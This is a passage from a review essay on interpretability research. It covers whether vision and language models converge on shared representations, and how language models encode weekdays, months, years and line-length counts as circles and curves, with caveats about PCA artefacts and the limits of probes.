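| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The overlap has to fall as the tolerance tightens, so the fall alone is not evidence against convergence. If every shared link differed by between 10% and 20%, the figures for the two looser tolerances would look much like these. Agreement of this kind may also be weak evidence for convergence, because distances in high-dimensional spaces tend to be similar anyway.

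The trend with model size is more informative, because shrinking all the scores by the same factor would leave it unchanged. Within families of language models, the average rank correlation between size and neighbour overlap was 0.91 without distance weights, 0.74 with $t = 1$ and 0.38 with $t = 0.1$. For trees, the correlation fell from 0.77 to 0.65 and then 0.39. Each family contained only three to five models, but the trend weakened significantly as the tolerance tightened from 1 to 0.0001 (permutation test). The results were similar for videos and their descriptions. Larger models therefore seem to agree more on which items are linked, but there is less evidence that they agree more on distances.

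The claim about global structure is weaker than it looks, because tree overlap closely tracks neighbour overlap, with a rank correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the fact that every minimum spanning tree links each item to its nearest neighbour. In the vision and language models it studied, these links made up about 88% of the links shared by two trees.

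In the example with three pairs on a line, the trees of models A and B share three of their five links, an overlap of 0.6. All three shared links join the two items within a pair, so the overlap doesn't show whether the models arrange the pairs in the same way. In real models, Shi and colleagues found more shared links of other kinds than chance would produce, but they could not establish that the number grows with model size.

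### Whether the global trend really vanished

Shi and colleagues also question the evidence against global convergence. They argue that the calibration can remove a real trend because it compares the highest real score with the highest shuffled score, and these may come from different layers.

Suppose one layer of a language model has a CKA of 0.5 with a vision model, and the chance threshold for that layer alone is 0.2. Another layer scores 0.5 even when the captions are shuffled, because its activity is spread over many dimensions. The maximum across layers is 0.5 for both real and shuffled data, so the calibrated score is 0. Calibrating only the layer with the 0.2 threshold would give (0.5 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2), or about 0.38. If larger models have more layers with high chance levels, their calibrated scores can fall even when similarity in the other layers is unchanged.

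For the LLaMA family of language models, calibrating the maximum changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. Shi and colleagues could predict this drop from each model's features alone, without comparing vision with language. When they fixed the layer in advance, halfway through the network or at the end, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its original sign. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. Researchers still need to correct for layer search when they report a maximum, but a maximum may be the wrong summary for detecting a trend.

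### Larger collections and finer distinctions

Even the agreement on neighbours may be less local than it sounds. Among 1,024 images, an image's ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%, and they may share little with it beyond a broad category. When Koepke and colleagues kept the original images but searched for neighbours in much larger collections, the similarity between a vision model and a language model at $k = 10$ fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million.

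In a larger collection, each model finds closer matches, but not necessarily the same ones. For a photograph of a car, the vision model's nearest match might be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues instead set the neighbourhood to 1% of the collection, the similarity stayed stable as the collection grew.

Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to the shrinking neighbourhood. This is compatible with vision and language models agreeing on broad categories but not on finer distinctions. The fall isn't inevitable, because pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

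More detailed captions made vision and language models more similar, but not as similar as two vision models are to each other. Koepke and colleagues generated captions of up to 500 words for a set of labelled photographs, but similarity stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. At that point, CKA between vision and language models was 83–92% of its value between two vision models. For a rank correlation of all pairwise distances, the equivalent figure was only 51–58%. CKA depends mostly on a few dominant directions, so it can be high when models share a coarse layout but differ in the details.

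The original trend also weakened in newer models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, including recent ones, and found that similarity to vision models levelled off as scores on reasoning and knowledge tests rose. The trend partly continued on two older language benchmarks. The study kept the vision models fixed, so it doesn't show what would happen if both kinds of model improved together.

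### What shuffling cannot exclude

A score above the shuffled level shows that two models arrange matching items in related ways, but it does not show why. Shuffling breaks the link between an image and its caption without changing the models' training data or design. If shared data or a shared design makes two models treat matching items alike, that similarity will raise the real score but not the shuffled scores.

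Shared training data is an obvious possible explanation for the agreement between models. People photograph and write about many of the same things and group them into the same categories, so image and text data from the internet overlap even when a model is trained on only one of them. Koepke and colleagues expect this overlap to produce agreement on broad categories. The comparison also included versions of CLIP, a vision model trained on images together with their captions. As expected, CLIP was more similar to language models than the other vision models were. Agreement could therefore reflect what people choose to photograph and describe, as well as the world itself.

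Architecture may also affect convergence. All 29 models in the calibrated image–caption comparison were transformers, so the study can't show whether other architectures would lead to the same neighbours. Two smaller studies suggest that architecture matters. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) trained networks to predict how a scene changes, starting from different vision models. Those based on vision transformers became more alike, while one based on a convolutional network diverged from them. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found higher CKA among three language models that read text in one direction than between any of them and a model that reads in both. Mutual nearest-neighbour scores did not separate the two kinds of model. Models with different architectures also tend to differ in training data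 and objectives, so neither comparison isolates the effect of architecture.

Huh and colleagues themselves list other influences that models share. Researchers often aim for systems that reason like people, and they favour designs that run well on available hardware. Both tendencies could make models more alike without making them more accurate.

Agreement also depends on the items used to compare the models. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a set of latent vectors depends on both the model and its test data, so the models alone are unlikely to explain the similarity. If the test items fall into obvious groups, networks with little else in common may still group them alike. Random-weight controls address part of this problem by showing how much structure comes from the inputs. Gröger and colleagues passed the same inputs through unrelated random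 networks and found a calibrated CKA of zero, but those inputs were Gaussian noise, which has none of the clusters that a random network could preserve from real photographs or text.

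## Circles and curves in language models

Two models can place the same things close together even if neither uses that arrangement. The small networks trained on modular addition did use their circles, but addition was their only task. Large language models train on all kinds of text, and nothing in that training specifies a circle, but they still contain circles and curves. Researchers have tested what some of these shapes do.

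### Circles for weekdays and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for such shapes with SAEs. Because a circle spans two dimensions and each SAE latent represents only one direction, they expected the sparsity penalty to make an SAE cover a circle with many latents, each pointing to a different place on it. So they grouped latents with similar directions, reconstructed the model's activations from one group at a time, and plotted the principal components. In GPT-2, the plots for three groups showed the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order around a circle.

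Engels and colleagues also checked that each circle was a single two-dimensional feature instead of two separate features. On a circle, knowing one coordinate narrows the other to two values, however we rotate the axes, whereas the coordinates of a round Gaussian cloud are independent. The three groups ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000 on a score based partly on this dependence. Engels and colleagues could not say why they found so few other interpretable groups.

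One way to test whether models use the circles is to ask them questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about as many as guessing would give, so having the circles does not guarantee that a model can do the arithmetic.

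The intervention used a linear map fitted from the model's activations at the weekday's name to points on a circle. To change Monday to Thursday, it moved the activation to Thursday's point and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector. The plane therefore contains enough information for later layers to distinguish the days, but the experiment does not show that the model adds by moving around the circle.

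### Adding months in base ten

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B adds months differently. To find the month six months after August, it computes 8 + 6 = 14 and then converts 14 to February.

They searched for small subspaces whose contents they could swap between prompts with a predictable effect on the answer. At the last token of the question, the starting month and the number of months to add were separately available until layer 18, and the result was available immediately afterwards. Probes could not reliably find a circle of answers at that token until layers 22 to 25. If the model had computed the result by rotating around a circle of months, the circle should have been present when the result first became available.

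Swaps between different tasks gave more direct evidence. When Feucht and colleagues copied the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. For months, such swaps worked about as often as the model normally answers correctly. When they copied the result of a month question into an ordinary addition problem, the model never answered with a month, and in over 60% of cases it gave the predicted sum, such as 14, or that sum plus 100. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but they produced different numbers after copying, which a position on a month circle could not explain because it would be the same for both.

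Some of the model's mistakes come from the conversion. On month questions it answered wrongly, such as twenty months after October, copying still revealed the correct sum in 63% of cases.

Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that layer cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons respond in waves that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers. So the model calculates with circles that represent ordinary numbers. On the circle with period 10, for instance, 8 and 6 add up to 4, the last digit of 14.

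Feucht and colleagues could change answers through these circles only by making the new values ten times as large as usual, which suggests that the model also relies on other information. They studied only one model, so other models may add months differently. Their result is compatible with that of Engels and colleagues, since later layers can get the month in the question from the month circle even if the addition happens elsewhere.

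### Whether the ring is continuous

If the seven days of the week lie on a circle, this suggests that the positions between them also have meaning. Engels and colleagues found some evidence for this, as "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested the idea in Llama 3.1 8B and two other models.

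Explicit clock times caused shifts in the expected direction, but of at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size to those from clock times.

They then used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the weekday's activation halfway to the next or previous day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large change along a direction that separates early from late, and lies outside the ring, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. A random change of the same size had almost no effect. The model represents the time of day along this separate direction rather than in the positions between weekdays on the ring.

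The gaps between days on the ring also stay empty when the day is uncertain. When a prompt said that a flight usually left on Monday and sometimes on Tuesday, the activation moved towards the centre of the ring but stayed in line with one of the two days. The gaps stay empty in ordinary text too. Gupta and colleagues took nearly 50,000 short web excerpts ending in a weekday and replaced that day with each of the other six. The activations for any one day were widely scattered, but most of the scatter came from the preceding text, which shifted the activations for all seven days together. Subtracting this shared shift left seven separate clusters.

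An earlier study moved the activation along a smooth curve through the seven days of the week and found that the model's predictions also changed smoothly. But it did this in a late layer, where activations translate almost directly into output probabilities. When Gupta and colleagues made the same kind of change in layer 2, the model's behaviour hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days.

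The evidence therefore favours seven separate states arranged in a circle. The smooth ring comes from the researchers' curve-fitting, which would connect any seven points. Part of the stepwise behaviour comes from the model's tendency to raise or lower the probability of weekday names, though a weaker stepwise pattern remained when those names were excluded. Weekdays are also discrete themselves, so a circle of colours might well be continuous.

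### Counting the characters in a line

The number of characters in a line can take many more values than the day of the week. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku uses this number to break lines in fixed-width text. In one example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42. The word "tin" would still fit, but "aluminum" would bring the line to 51, so the model should start a new line. The model receives tokens instead of characters, and its input doesn't explicitly include token lengths or the line width.

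Gurnee and colleagues wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the model's early activations for each character count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance between these averages, and the first three showed a curve like a helix. A linear probe still predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985. An accurate linear probe therefore doesn't show that the representation is a straight line.

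The model uses attention heads to compare the current count with the width of earlier lines. An attention head transforms the vectors of two tokens with separate matrices and attends strongly from one to the other if the dot product of the results is large. Before this transformation, the vector for a count and the vector for the same line width have a cosine of at most about 0.25. In what Gurnee and colleagues call a boundary head, the matrices rotate the curves formed by the count and width vectors so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, with a cosine close to 1. The head therefore attends to the previous line break when the current line is almost full, whatever the line width. In a random head from the same layer, the two curves were almost unrelated.

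This comparison needs at least two dimensions. If the model stored the count and the width as single numbers, their product would grow with the count instead of peaking where the two match.

Several boundary heads respond at different distances from the end of the line, and their combined output gives the number of characters left. Near the end of the network, the model represents this number and the length of the next word along almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

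Several heads also combine to produce the curve. The outputs of each important first-layer head lie nearly along a line, and only the sum across heads is curved. Five of these heads together predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and 11 heads from the first two layers reach 0.97.

To test the count's role, Gurnee and colleagues removed the curve's subspace and, for comparison, random subspaces of the same size. Removing the curve's subspace greatly increased the model's error only when the next token was a line break. In the aluminium example, they replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for other counts. Changing just the six-dimensional part was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

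They also used their account to predict a mistake. Some of the heads that attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@", which marks positions in files that list changes to code. Inserting "@@" into the prose, without changing the line's length, drew these heads away from the line break and disrupted the model's prediction. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and most of the exceptions were also related to code or separators. This is strong evidence for the proposed mechanism, because they would not have predicted the error from the shape of the curve alone.

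It is less clear how much the exact shape matters. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that removing a helix fitted to the character counts had little effect at widths within the main range studied, but increasingly harmed line breaking on wider lines. The paper also fine-tuned a model in four ways and measured how many characters its line breaks were off by:

| What the fine-tuning rewarded | Average error in characters |
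|---|---|
| Breaking lines correctly | 4.6 |
| Arranging the counts along an ideal helix | 7.3 |
| Predicting the count directly | 7.9 |
| Arranging the counts evenly along a line | 8.4 |

The helix did better than the straight line, but training on the task itself did best. Across counts from 20 to 300, that training only raised the activations' fit to the ideal helix from 0.18 to 0.19, so a model can evidently break lines well without a clean helix.

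### How word statistics produce circles

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains where circles and curves could come from. The explanation starts from how often two words appear near each other, compared with chance. For two months, this depends mainly on the time between them, so it is about the same for January and February as for June and July.

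A simplified example with the four seasons shows why this leads to a circle. Suppose each season has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.5 with the seasons before and after it, and 0 with the opposite one. The average similarity is 0.5, and subtracting it leaves 0.5, 0 and −0.5. These are the dot products between four points a quarter-turn apart on a circle of radius 0.71. Any method that reproduces these values as dot products will therefore place the seasons on a circle.

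In general, if similarity depends only on the distance around a cycle, the principal components are sine and cosine waves. Karkada and colleagues found that for months and years, similarity falls roughly exponentially with distance. If one full cycle has length 2 and $\sigma$ sets how slowly the similarity falls, the wave that goes around $n$ times has an amplitude proportional to

$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2}}.$$

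With $\sigma = 1$, the first three amplitudes are 0.43, 0.22 and 0.15. The slowest wave has the largest amplitude, so a plot of the first two components shows a circle. The faster waves appear as ripples in later components. For sequences that don't repeat, such as historical years, the theory predicts an open curve with similar ripples.

These predictions closely matched both the internal representations of large language models and word embeddings trained on Wikipedia. The proof covers only the word embeddings, which have no layers that could do arithmetic. Circles can therefore arise without any need to add months, which would explain why GPT-2 has them but can't do that arithmetic.

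The months still formed a circle after Karkada and colleagues deleted all information about how often months appear near one another. (They left out May because the word has another meaning.) Other words also carry information about the season, since "ski" appears more often near "December" and "beach" near "August". A few of these seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but number words were not.

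Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, ask what distances along such a curve mean. They assume that for nearby values of a quantity, the cosine between two vectors depends only on the distance $d$ between the values, so that it equals $g(d^2)$ for some smooth function $g$. For vectors of length 1, the cosine also fixes the distance between them. Since $g(0) = 1$, that distance for two nearby values is approximately

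$$\sqrt{2-2g(d^2)} \approx \sqrt{-2g'(0)}\;d.$$

Every short step along the curve is therefore stretched by the same factor, and so is any path along it. The theory doesn't determine which distance between values a model will use, so Modell and colleagues tested several candidates.

In GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century lay along a curve in almost perfect order, but more recent years were further apart. The distances fitted a logarithmic scale of time before 2019, the year of GPT-2's release, much better than an ordinary scale of years, with a correlation of 0.99. On the logarithmic scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. Modell and colleagues chose this scale after the ordinary one had failed, so it needs testing on other models. For the days of the year, the ordinary circular distance fitted well, with a correlation of 0.97.

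### The same shapes from noise

PCA can also produce circles and waves from meaningless data. Take four random vectors $e_1$ to $e_4$ of length 1 in a space with thousands of dimensions. They will be almost exactly at right angles to each other. Now blend each one with the next, going around in a loop:

$$x_1 = \frac{e_1+e_2}{\sqrt2},\quad x_2 = \frac{e_2+e_3}{\sqrt2},\quad x_3 = \frac{e_3+e_4}{\sqrt2},\quad x_4 = \frac{e_4+e_1}{\sqrt2}.$$

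Each blend has a dot product of 1 with itself, 0.5 with each neighbour (they share a vector), and 0 with the opposite blend. These dot products match those for the seasons, so PCA gives the same circle, here produced by the blending alone.

A random walk doesn't return to its start, so it gives an open curve. After three steps along $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$, the first two principal components place the walk's four positions at (0.85, 0.35), (0.35, −0.35), (−0.35, −0.35) and (−0.85, 0.35). These points form a U, and the two components capture 88% of the variance, even though each step was perpendicular to the others.

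Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein prove that long random walks produce looping Lissajous curves. Karkada and colleagues predict Lissajous curves for words too, and their theory rests on the same mathematics. In both cases, similarity depends on separation, so PCA produces waves. The similarity has a different source in each case, but a plot of the curves can't show which source produced them.

Data other than random walks can also produce such waves. Dyer and Kording describe 2023 work by Shinn that found them in signals that merely change smoothly over time or space, and in time-shifted copies of one signal. They add that PCA on ordinary images also gives waves, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar.

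We can therefore infer little from the ripples in the curves for years and character counts alone. Gurnee and colleagues produced similar ripples in a simulation in which 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere attracted their near neighbours and repelled the rest. They think the ripples arise when many distinguishable values have to fit into a few dimensions.

Noise is a much worse explanation for the order of the weekdays. In the blended example, we chose the order. Seven unrelated points could lie around a circle in 360 different orders, if we ignore rotations and mirror images, so the chance of matching the calendar is one in 360. For 12 months, it is about one in 20 million. Gupta and colleagues confirmed that the shortest loop through the seven weekdays follows the calendar.

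This argument doesn't help with character counts. Neighbouring counts occur at similar places in a line, so anything that changes gradually along the line would put them in order. Other controls can help to separate a meaningful curve from an artefact:

- **New data.** Researchers can find the components on one set of examples and plot another set on them. A second random walk would not reproduce the first one's pattern, because it would move in different directions. Gupta and colleagues found the weekday plane with a third of their web excerpts and analysed the rest.
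- **Equally smooth noise.** A null model should have the same similarity between neighbours as the real data. Shuffling the items destroys that similarity, so a smooth but meaningless curve would easily beat a shuffled one.
- **Matched interventions.** Removing or changing the curve should affect the behaviour it supposedly controls more than an equally large change elsewhere does.

New data alone can't rule out something that changes gradually in every text, such as position in the line. Replacing one character count with another was more informative, because it changed the count's representation while the text stayed the same.

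### Features that are easy to miss

The leading principal components aren't always the directions that most affect the model's output. Suppose one feature takes the values 1 and −1 in a latent space and another takes 0.2 and −0.2, each value equally often. The first accounts for 96% of the variance. If the next layer multiplies only the second feature by 5, both have the same influence on the output.

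*Representation biases* (2025) argues that such imbalances limit what we can learn from representations. It finds that models trained on several tasks have very similar representations to models trained only on an easy one. The easy, linear features that dominate these representations do affect the models' behaviour, so an analysis that finds them is right about those, but it can miss harder, nonlinear features unless researchers already know what to look for. To measure the nonlinear features, the paper relied on knowing every pattern that could represent them, which is rarely possible in natural systems. Similarity scores between models have the same weakness, since they can be high when the models share their easy features but differ in the rest.

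Encrypted computation is the extreme case. Suppose we hide two bits, $a$ and $b$, by combining them with random bits $r$ and $s$. Writing $\oplus$ for XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1, we have

$$(a\oplus r)\oplus(b\oplus s) = (a\oplus b)\oplus(r\oplus s).$$

A computer can therefore combine the hidden bits without revealing $a$ or $b$, and someone with the key $r\oplus s$ can recover $a \oplus b$. If $r$ and $s$ are chosen at random for each input, a probe given only the hidden bits can do no better than guessing. Homomorphic encryption extends this idea to more general calculations, and shows that a system can compute something without leaving a readable trace of it in its intermediate values. This possibility gives no reason to expect ordinary training to produce such a code. The network would also have to store the random bits somewhere, and a broader search might find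 them.

### What a shape, a probe and an intervention establish

A circle or curve in a plot shows that similarity between activations varies regularly with some quantity. If the order of the points along it is unlikely to arise by chance, the model or its data must contain information about that quantity. The shape doesn't show that the model uses this information or that the gaps between the points mean anything.

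A successful probe shows that the information is available in a simple form, but word statistics can produce this too. Karkada and colleagues prove that a linear probe can recover a word's position in time or space from the waves in its embedding, because a sum of enough waves can approximate a straight line. The error shrinks as the probe uses more components. Linear probes for dates and places can therefore succeed even on word embeddings, which involve no further computation on that information.

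Interventions can show that later layers respond to the information, but only for the layer, token and behaviour tested. When Engels and colleagues changed the weekday circle, the answers changed as expected, but this did not establish whether the model adds by rotation. Further interventions, which moved sums between different tasks, showed that Llama 3.1 8B adds months as ordinary numbers. An intervention can also create activations that the model never produces by itself, and the points between weekdays seem to be examples. The model's response to such activations is weak evidence of how it normally works.
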